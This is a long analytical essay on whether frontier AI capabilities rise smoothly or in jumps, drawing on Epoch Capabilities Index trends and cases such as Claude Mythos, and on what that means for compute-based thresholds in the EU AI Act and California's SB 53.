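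It is much harder to predict when a particular model will gain a particular ability. For abilities that no model shows yet, the method of Snell and colleagues could predict only as far as models trained with two to four times as much compute, and it was tested on tasks far easier than those that would worry a regulator. Even a good forecast of when models typically acquire an ability does not establish whether the next model will have it. A rule about a specific danger therefore needs a test of the finished model. A reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about its successor, or even about a model that differs only in its random seed.

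## Has the frontier jumped over time?

Experiments on scale keep the training method fixed and change the size of the model. Governments, however, face a series of new models from different companies, trained in different ways. The frontier is the set of best models available at any time. Plotted by release date, its capabilities could rise in a straight line, in a line whose slope changes, or in steps.

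### One number from forty benchmarks

A single benchmark rarely stays useful long enough to show whether AI capabilities have risen smoothly or jumped. Early models score near zero on it, later ones get almost everything right, and only the few in between can be compared. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI progress, addresses this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score.

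The statistics come from school testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. With a third number, a, for how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, the usual formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software then searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the recorded scores. A model gets a high C if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark gets a high D if capable models do badly on it. The method can compare even two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

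Epoch AI set the scale by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. The scale has no meaningful zero, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. It is easier to think of a point as about 26 days of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

### A faster line since late 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the reasoning models that set a record on release and another to the non-reasoning models that set a record among non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6.

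On the day the first reasoning models came out, the new line was also higher than the old one, at 137.3 compared with 132.6. This step of nearly five points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. AI Impacts would not have counted it as a discontinuity, because its smallest category starts at ten years of progress. The change in slope matters more because it keeps widening the gap.

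Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek isolate the step fairly well. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, less than four weeks later. V3 scored 133.1 on the index and R1 scored 139.7. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP for R1. An 18% increase in compute therefore produced about a year of progress at the old rate, because DeepSeek used it for a new kind of training.

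An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025, found that progress had accelerated from 8 to 15 points a year. It dated the change to April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was available, and the 90% range for the date, March 2023 to August 2024, also ended before then. The likely reason is that the analysis required the two trend lines to meet, so the closest it could come to a step was a bend some months earlier. The two newer lines, if extended backwards, cross in early February 2024.

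The choice of starting point also affects the slope. The slope of 6 points a year comes from a line that begins with GPT-4 in March 2023, after which the frontier barely moved for a year. The slope of 8 comes from data that begin in December 2021. Progress sped up by a factor of about 1.9 or 2.3, depending on the analysis.

### Testing other shapes

A frontier that speeds up a little every month can look much like one that speeds up once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible shapes for the trend, including a single straight line, two separate lines, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to only the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This method penalises curves that fit old data closely but forecast badly.

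The analysis covered four measures of capability. On three of them (the index, a combined score for mathematics, and METR's time horizon), the best predictions came from two separate lines, with a one-off jump between them and a pace two to three times faster afterward. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure. The data rule out a constant pace since 2023 with some confidence, but they don't show whether the change was sudden.

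METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. In Epoch AI's compiled figures, the time horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, five minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Steady progress on this measure means a constant doubling time, but Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that the pace had quickened by 40% in October 2024, close to when reasoning models arrived. The newest values are very uncertain, with a range for Claude Opus 4.5 of under two hours to about 20 hours.

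The fourth measure, built from a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them much for these conditions. The measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss an acceleration. Still, Epoch AI points out that the three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Regulators writing rules about persuasion or laboratory work can't assume the same speed-up.

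All of these fits rest on very few models. The 14-point slope comes from 13 models and the 6-point slope from 10, while the analysis that found a bend in April 2024 used 17. Some records were also set by tiny margins. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in its score. The agreement between measures is weaker support than it seems, because models from the same few companies set the records on all of them.

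### GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2

The frontier always rises in steps when viewed up close, so the relevant measure is how far those steps depart from the trend. The table compares the best score at several dates with Epoch AI's fitted trend lines, using the non-reasoning line for the first two rows and the reasoning line for the rest.

| Date | Best model so far | Score | Trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
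| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 123.0 | +3.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 129.2 | −2.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Mid-August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 164.5 | −2.0 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.9 | +6.1 |

GPT-4 looks like the clearest jump. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it topped the index for roughly a year, while the next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Meta's largest LLaMA model, released a few weeks before GPT-4, scored 109.7, so GPT-4 would have looked like a very large jump to anyone following openly available models.

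GPT-4's long lead shows that competitors were slow, but GPT-4 itself may have fit the existing trend. In data going back to 2021, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 scored 125.8 a year later. That gain of about 7 points is close to the period's rate of 8 points a year. The comparison is uncertain because the 90% range for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122. If the true value was near the bottom of that range, GPT-4 was a large step, but there are too few old test results to find out.

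Claude Fable 5.2 is a better test because the trend was on record before the model came out. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 174, five points above the previous record. The line fitted to models up to June 2026 gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of the trend, and its score is at the top of the range expected from normal scatter.

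Part of the gap may come from revisions to the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the OpenAI model's score as 166 when it was new. By late October its score was 169, and Claude Fable 5.1's had risen from 164 to 166. Scores change as new test results come in, and the trend line predates these revisions. If scores at the top of the scale rose by two or three points during the autumn, Fable 5.2 is only three or four points above trend, well within the range.

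Bogaart and colleagues mention the debate about AI speeding up its own development, but caution that Fable 5.2 is one data point. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) now adds a second, GPT-6.2 Astra, which shares the top of the index with Fable 5.2. Two companies reaching the same level within weeks makes a fluke less likely, though any drift in the scale would affect both scores. A few more record-setting models should show whether the slope has changed again or the frontier was catching up after a flat summer.

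A developer's own models can improve much more abruptly than the frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October. Flash models are Google's smaller and cheaper line, so the comparison exaggerates the jump. But most rules apply to a particular company's next model, which can score nine points higher than its last one while the frontier barely moves.

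### Claude Mythos and software vulnerabilities

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company released it only to selected partners. Many people took it as proof that a dangerous ability had jumped. The evidence for a jump differs between finding a flaw and writing an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw.

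Mythos does seem to have been ahead of the trend on exploits. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) compiles the public evidence and, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, concludes that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend line and well past OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also describes a step up, but in a field that was already improving rapidly. It reports the largest gains in simulated attacks with many stages, and only continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles. One would expect this pattern if small gains at each stage multiply, as they do when only perfect answers count.

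It is less clear whether the ability to find security flaws has jumped. Organisations publish the flaws they discover in a common catalogue, and *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 serious ones from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. But Anthropic's partners were also spending far more on the search, and the count can't separate the effect of that spending from the effect of a better model.

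Mythos's lead was also short. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after the Mythos announcement and scored 162 on the cybersecurity version of the index, against 165 for Mythos and 157 for GPT-5.4 in March. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. By the middle of May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside testing suggesting that a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was as good as Mythos at both finding bugs and writing exploits. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as a notable jump in its own right. Mythos looks most like the steepest part of a rapid improvement across several companies.

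Mythos's seven-month jump was far smaller than the telegraph cable's two thousand years, but that is a long time in this field. GLM 5.3, the best open-weight model, trails the closed frontier in cybersecurity by only six to seven months, and anyone can download it and run it without the developer's safeguards. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which it has since built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Defenders can therefore lose as much time to a jump the size of Mythos as they normally have between a restricted model's debut and a public equivalent.

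### Why the index stays smooth while single abilities leap

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

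Over the same eight months, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 158.5 to 174, which was faster than trend but much less abrupt than the rise in test scores from below 1% to 79%. In the index's formula, the log-odds of a test score rise linearly with index points. Going from 1% to 79% takes 5.9 units of log-odds, which over 15.5 index points gives a steepness a of about 0.38 per point, or more, since the starting scores were below 1%. At that steepness, a test goes from 10% to 90% in at most 11.5 index points. This takes at most about ten months at 14 points a year, compared with almost two years at the old pace of 6 points a year. Steady growth on the index is thus compatible with very rapid change on a single test, and faster growth on the index makes scores on every test rise faster.

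The index is smooth partly because of how it is built. It measures capability in log-odds, and on that scale both the gradual and the steep curve of the two-curve model are straight lines. It also pools nearly 40 tests, so a jump on one test barely changes the total, just as a single task barely changes a model's average loss.

When performance on a task jumps depends on how difficult the task is. In Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, the best models went in six months from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic level. Mantell and Stewart report that at the hardest level, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games and most other models won almost none. A tester who used only the hardest level would have seen almost no progress during those six months. Some abilities hardly improve. In July 2026, Epoch AI found little sign that models got better at a complicated board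 game by playing it repeatedly, although the index had been climbing at its faster rate for almost two years.

A single overall score can hide differences even between broad skills. GPT-6 Astra first scored 166 overall, with a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single scale with four and finds that models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge, while human experts still lead on solving unfamiliar problems.

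Most rules about dangerous AI concern one ability, such as help with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, and the index is a poor guide to their timing. It may not include a test of that ability. Even if it does, models can go from rarely succeeding to reliably succeeding while the index rises by a dozen points. Between September 2024 and June 2026, each new record beat the last by 2.2 points on average. If success at an ability rises as steeply with the index as scores on ARC-AGI-3 do, a gain of that size takes a model from 10% success to 20%, which leaves time to react. A five-point gain, like Claude Fable 5.2's, takes it from 10% to 43% in a single release.

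## Triggers set by training compute

When governments in Brussels and Washington first wrote rules for advanced AI models, both began with training compute, because developers can count it and outsiders can check it. The argument for a compute threshold needs four premises:

1. Models trained with more compute are more capable.
2. The relation is steady enough that a given number of FLOP corresponds to a roughly known level of ability.
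3. The correspondence lasts, so a number written into law this year still marks about the same level of ability a few years later.
4. Developers know the number before they start training.

Ranking models by training compute is much easier to defend than claiming that a given number of FLOP produces a particular ability. Similarly, older children are usually taller, but they don't all reach 150 centimetres at the same age. More compute could improve every model, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP still might not correspond to any particular ability.

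### Heim and Koessler's filter and Hooker's objections

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that more compute lowers a model's loss, a lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. They concede that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, because all three correlations are loose.

Training compute has practical advantages as a trigger. Cloud companies can confirm how much a developer used without seeing its code or data, and cheating is hard because using less compute with the same methods produces a worse model. Cost also rises with compute. At an optimistic 2024 rental price for chips, the main training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, so a university lab won't cross either threshold by accident.

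Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute only as a first filter. Crossing the compute threshold should oblige a developer to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. It may also justify precautions, such as better security, but which safeguards the developer has to keep should depend on the test results. EU law already uses size in this way for websites, requiring platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create.

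Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, expects the thresholds to fail. No policy explains why it sets its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Better data and fine-tuning also let small models outperform large ones. Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion, and Aya 23, with 4.5% of BLOOM's parameters, outperformed BLOOM.

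Those comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because they use parameter counts instead of training compute and compare newer models with older ones. They show that methods improve, which is a problem for the premise that the correspondence lasts, but they are little evidence that compute doesn't matter.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index of several measures of risk. At the time, Hooker headed the research lab of Cohere, a company that sells language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) made the same argument to policymakers and added that a fixed threshold encourages developers to game the compute count.

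The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest, since Heim and Koessler also want other measures alongside compute. Their main reply is that a filter can be crude because closer examination follows. This works for harmless models that the filter catches, since testing can clear them, but not for dangerous models that it misses, because nobody examines those. A compute filter therefore needs a threshold well below the level at which anyone expects danger, and regulators have to accept the extra work.

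### The premises under smooth growth and under a jump

The claim that more compute brings more ability is the best supported. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, points out that the most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Exceptions include Chinchilla, which beat Gopher with the same compute, and training runs that differed only in their random seed but produced models of different ability. If ability grows smoothly, such exceptions amount to a few points on an exam. If it jumps, one of two models with the same training compute may have a dangerous ability that the other lacks.

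Hooker's objection that nobody has justified the thresholds also matters more if capabilities jump, because a threshold set slightly too high can then exempt models that nearly always succeed, as on the steep curve. Heim and Koessler reply that the threshold is a precaution. Regulators cover models at or above the frontier because nobody yet knows what these models can do, and setting the threshold below the frontier adds a margin of safety. This precaution works if the jump happens above the threshold.

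The fourth premise, that developers know the compute count in advance, doesn't depend on whether capabilities grow smoothly or jump, but knowing the count is more useful if they jump. Tests of the current model may then find no sign of a capability the next model will have, and planned compute is one of the few facts known about the next model before it exists. This is the best reason to keep a compute threshold, even for someone who accepts most of Hooker's criticisms.

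The remaining premise, that the correspondence lasts, has turned out to be the weakest of the four, and the EU's law shows how much depends on it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Every company that puts such a model on the market, called a provider, must supply documentation and respect copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

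Article 51 places a model in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the notice must include the estimated compute and the method used to estimate it.

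The presumption is rebuttable. Under Article 52, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, which allows harmless models to be excluded. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only definite cutoff Article 51 gives officials.

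The compute threshold can also miss models that should be covered, so the Act lets the Commission designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria for this decision, including the model's size, the quality of its data, its types of input and output, its test results and its number of users. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one of the annex's criteria concerns compute.

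*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power to designate ESM3, a language model for biology trained largely on protein data. The Commission could do so even though ESM3 was trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the amount in the presumption, partly because the model's inputs and outputs are unusual. One would expect the general compute threshold to fail in biology. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and that scaling laws for them are not well established.

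Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Heim and Koessler suspect that including hardware was a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips let more companies reach 10^25 FLOP but don't change what a model trained with that much compute can do.

| Part of the Act | What it relies on | What happens if the relation fails |
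|---|---|---|
| Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | A steady relation between compute and ability | Capable models below the line escape |
| Notice within two weeks | A count that is known early | Officials still hear of large training runs |
| Rebuttal | Evidence about the particular model | Harmless models can leave, but missed ones stay missed |
| Power to amend the line | Officials who notice the change in time | It can correct slow drift but is late for a jump |
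| Designation under Annex XIII | Someone who notices the model | It can catch a missed model once that model exists |

The presumption and the notice apply in ordinary cases, and the last three rows are backups. Only two of the tools can cover a model that the presumption missed, and both require an official or an expert to spot the problem first.

The definition of high-impact capabilities has its own weakness because it compares models with one another. Heim and Koessler read it as a moving standard that follows the frontier. On that reading, if one company leaps ahead, its competitors' models no longer match the most advanced ones, so the competitors have a better argument for leaving the upper tier, even though their models are just as dangerous as before.

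### What counts as training, and whose model it is

Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, counts all the compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large first run in which a model learns from general text. They argue that scaling laws describe that run and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, or 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so recounting compute for each version would be a burden.

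The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also use compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission did not think it feasible to list the abilities such a model must have, so it chose a compute threshold plus the kinds of output the model produces. The threshold is 10^23 FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the working draft had suggested 10^22. The tenfold change suggests that no one could firmly tie aIevel of compute to a particular ability.

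As a rule of thumb under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This threshold makes sense if capability grows steadily with compute, since a small addition should then make only a small difference. It also spares thousands of businesses that adapt a model for customer service from being treated as providers of a new one.

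DeepSeek's R1 shows how the rule can go wrong. If a different company had made R1 from V3 with the same 18% of extra compute, that company would have stayed well under the one-third limit and would not have counted as the provider of a new model under the guidelines. A company modifying a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could stay below the limit while adding almost 10^25 FLOP, the amount that triggers the presumption for a new model.

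### Enforcement and the review of the line in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In between, an EU amendment to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI by 12 to 16 months and added two prohibitions, but withdrew nothing that already applied, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The compute threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in September 2026.

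The Commission has known for some time that its compute threshold is a problem. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the threshold a priority for 2026 but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. If the note is a fair guide, the Commission gave priority to the part of the law that assumes capabilities rise steadily with compute, and postponed part of the safeguard for cases where they don't. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to set one.

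Critics immediately complained that the threshold would soon cover too many models. As of July 2024, one model available in the EU had officially crossed 10^25 FLOP, and outside estimates put a few more above it. Bertuzzi wrote that tens more would cross within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26, with the number growing faster each year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically, and points out that the Act contains no formula for adjusting it.

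The American precedent ended before this problem arose. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. No developer had officially reported a model above the 10^26 threshold by July 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's law still uses the 10^26 figure.

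### How a line goes stale without a jump

Raising the line would cut the number of regulated models, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Suppose that they cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year. What took 10^26 FLOP then takes

10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

two years later, and the requirement drops below 10^25 about five weeks after that. Threefold is a round assumption. If efficiency doubles every nine months, as an estimate mentioned earlier has it, the rate is about 2.5-fold a year and the same fall takes two and a half years.

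The cost of reaching a given capability falls faster than the compute required, because each dollar also buys more compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. Combined with algorithms that become three times as efficient each year, this would cut the cost of a $70 million training run to about $4 million in two years, which many more organisations could afford.

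The two curves from the first section show how this affects a regulator who relies on the EU's threshold. Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP of training compute to have an even chance of completing some dangerous task, and this requirement then falls threefold each year. The table tracks the most capable exempt model, which is trained with just under 10^25 FLOP.

| Years later | FLOP for an even chance | Success of exempt model, gradual curve | Success of exempt model, steep curve |
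|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10% | practically 0% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 24% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 47% | 27% |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 72% | 99.99% |

On the gradual curve, exempt models get somewhat better each year, and after three years the compute threshold no longer usefully separates them from regulated models. On the steep curve, the threshold appears to work perfectly for a year but is useless two years later.

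Officials at least get a warning of this kind of drift. The first model to gain the ability needed 10^26 FLOP, so it crossed the threshold and its developer had to test it. Officials then have roughly two years before developers can train models with the same ability using too little compute to trigger testing. These later models may come from smaller companies with less money for safety.

Heim and Koessler treat the rate at which algorithms become more efficient as an upper limit on how fast the compute threshold should fall. Regulators may have reason to keep the threshold where it is or raise it if defences improve or a model that once seemed worrying turns out to be harmless. But the decision to raise or lower it must depend on what officials have learned about danger. If they raise it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP only because too many models cross it, and algorithms have meanwhile improved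 threefold a year for two years, the new threshold is 90 times the compute needed for whatever ability the old one marked.

Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now. This measure adjusts training compute to account for better algorithms. Measuring algorithmic efficiency requires choosing a capability to measure it against, and there is no agreement on which one to use. The calculation also requires a finished model and often a company's trade secrets, so regulators would lose the early, checkable number that made compute attractive.

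Developers may speed up the drift on purpose. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives companies another reason to find ways to use less compute. Heim and Koessler distinguish such progress from evasion, and legally they have a point, but the resulting model is just as capable either way.

### Reinforcement learning

Better algorithms gradually lower the compute needed to reach a given capability. Reinforcement learning lowered it more abruptly, because it adds far more ability per additional FLOP than more pre-training would. Before the reasoning models, a year of progress at the frontier came from four to five times more compute and algorithms about 2.5 times better, which together are worth at least a tenfold increase in compute. If R1's gain over V3 equals a year of that progress, DeepSeek got the benefit of a tenfold increase with 18% more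 compute. This is a rough calculation, but the EU's threshold and the American order's also differ by a factor of ten. By the estimates given earlier, both DeepSeek models stayed under 10^25 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this. They cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and suggested that regulators leave a safety margin of about one order of magnitude. But they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually over an extended period. For leading models, much of the change came within months of the first reasoning model.

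Their advice to count only pre-training has held up less well. As they said, including reinforcement learning makes little difference to the total while it remains a small share. But if developers keep increasing the compute they use for it, a count that leaves it out will miss a growing part of what makes a model capable. The EU's broader count is safer, although it still treats a FLOP of reinforcement learning as equal to a FLOP of pre-training.

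Caputo warned in January 2025 that almost every law on frontier AI assumed that larger pre-training runs drive progress. The essay relied partly on press reports, still disputed, that pre-training was reaching its limits. Even if those reports are wrong, the warning holds as long as models can also improve in another way, and the faster progress since late 2024 suggests that they can.

### Compute spent while answering

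A model can also gain ability after training ends. Users can let it reason for longer, sample many answers and keep the best, or connect it to software that lets it use tools. The computation a model does while answering, which AI researchers call inference compute, doesn't count towards any training total.

On the gradual curve, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP succeeds one time in ten. Seven independent attempts give an attacker a 52% chance of at least one success, as good as a single attempt with a model trained on ten times the compute. On the steep curve, the same model would need more than two billion attempts for an even chance. Repeated attempts therefore weaken a compute threshold most when ability grows smoothly. They can also matter on the steep curve if a model is close to the threshold. At 10^25.5 FLOP, about 41,000 attempts give an even chance, which is feasible for attacks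 on software because a program can check each attempt.

Adding inference compute to the training total wouldn't help. A model with 900 billion parameters needs about 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so a thousand answers of 10,000 tokens each take 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP. That is less than a five-millionth of 10^26 FLOP, too little to affect whether a model crosses a training threshold.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares how the AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code treat inference, and finds that none attaches an obligation to it. The comparison covers only these three, and only the AI Act is binding law today. Ansari also suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 with enough inference. The figures are illustrative, not measured, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall well below both training-compute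 thresholds.

The AI Act does partly account for inference. Once a model is in the upper tier, its provider has to evaluate it, and a good evaluation gives the model tools and time to reason. The number of users is also one of the Annex XIII criteria. The gap is mainly in models below the threshold, which nobody has to evaluate for systemic risk no matter how much inference compute their users apply.

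It is hard to decide what should trigger a rule on inference. A training run is one large job by one identifiable customer, whereas inference reaches a cloud company as enormous numbers of small requests, many sent by programs, and inspecting them intrudes on users' privacy. Ansari reviewed twenty ways of monitoring or restricting inference and found that fifteen rely on technology that large providers already use commercially. These work if the company running the model cooperates. None was adequate against a capable state running its own models, and controls at a cloud provider can't reach people who download a model and run it on their own machines.

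## The 10^26 line in US state law and the models below it

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It relies more heavily on its compute threshold than the EU's AI Act does. European officials can designate a model that falls below the EU's threshold, but Californian officials have no such power. If California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is too high, only a new law can cover the models it misses.

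### What SB 53 counts

The statutory definition published by the California Department of Technology says that a frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic.

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This avoids the problem with counting only pre-training, since the total for a model like DeepSeek's R1 includes V3's compute as well as its own. But the text doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU's recital includes. On a plain reading, a company that trains a small model on a large model's output counts only the small model's own training.

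A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run it intends to take past the threshold, so it knows its legal position before the model exists. If it also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. The table draws on the analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

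| Duty | Model above 10^26 FLOP, large company | Model above 10^26 FLOP, smaller company | Model below 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | No | No |
| Summarise risk assessments at release | Yes | No | No |
| Publish basic facts at release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Encouraged, not required |

A large developer's framework must state which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and how the company tests for them. The law therefore resembles the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, which selects models for closer examination, except that the company designs the examination itself.

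The duties depend on both the company and the model. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP remains a frontier developer, but it can release another model trained below the threshold without a framework or release report for that model.

### How the bill lost its adjustable parts

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 also set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and a training cost of more than $100 million, but it would have created a board that could update the scope by regulation. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. He then appointed a group of experts, who advised in June 2025 that policymakers should be able to change both the numbers in such a law and what it measures.

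An early version of SB 53 had some of this flexibility because it let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by rulemaking, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. To satisfy opponents, legislators later removed that power and excluded all foundation models below the compute threshold. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. Newsom signed the amended bill, although he had vetoed an earlier one partly because it ignored small models.

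In its final analysis, the committee acknowledged that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm, and that compute may not remain the best proxy. The text of the act in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

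The analysis also includes the assumption behind the threshold, which is unusual for this kind of law. It attributes AI progress mostly to scaling, which would mean that the frontier models at any time are generally those trained with the most compute. It cites a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much compute as models in 2023. If the largest models of 2023 used a little over 10^25 FLOP, those 2026 models would use more than 10^27, well above the 10^26 threshold.

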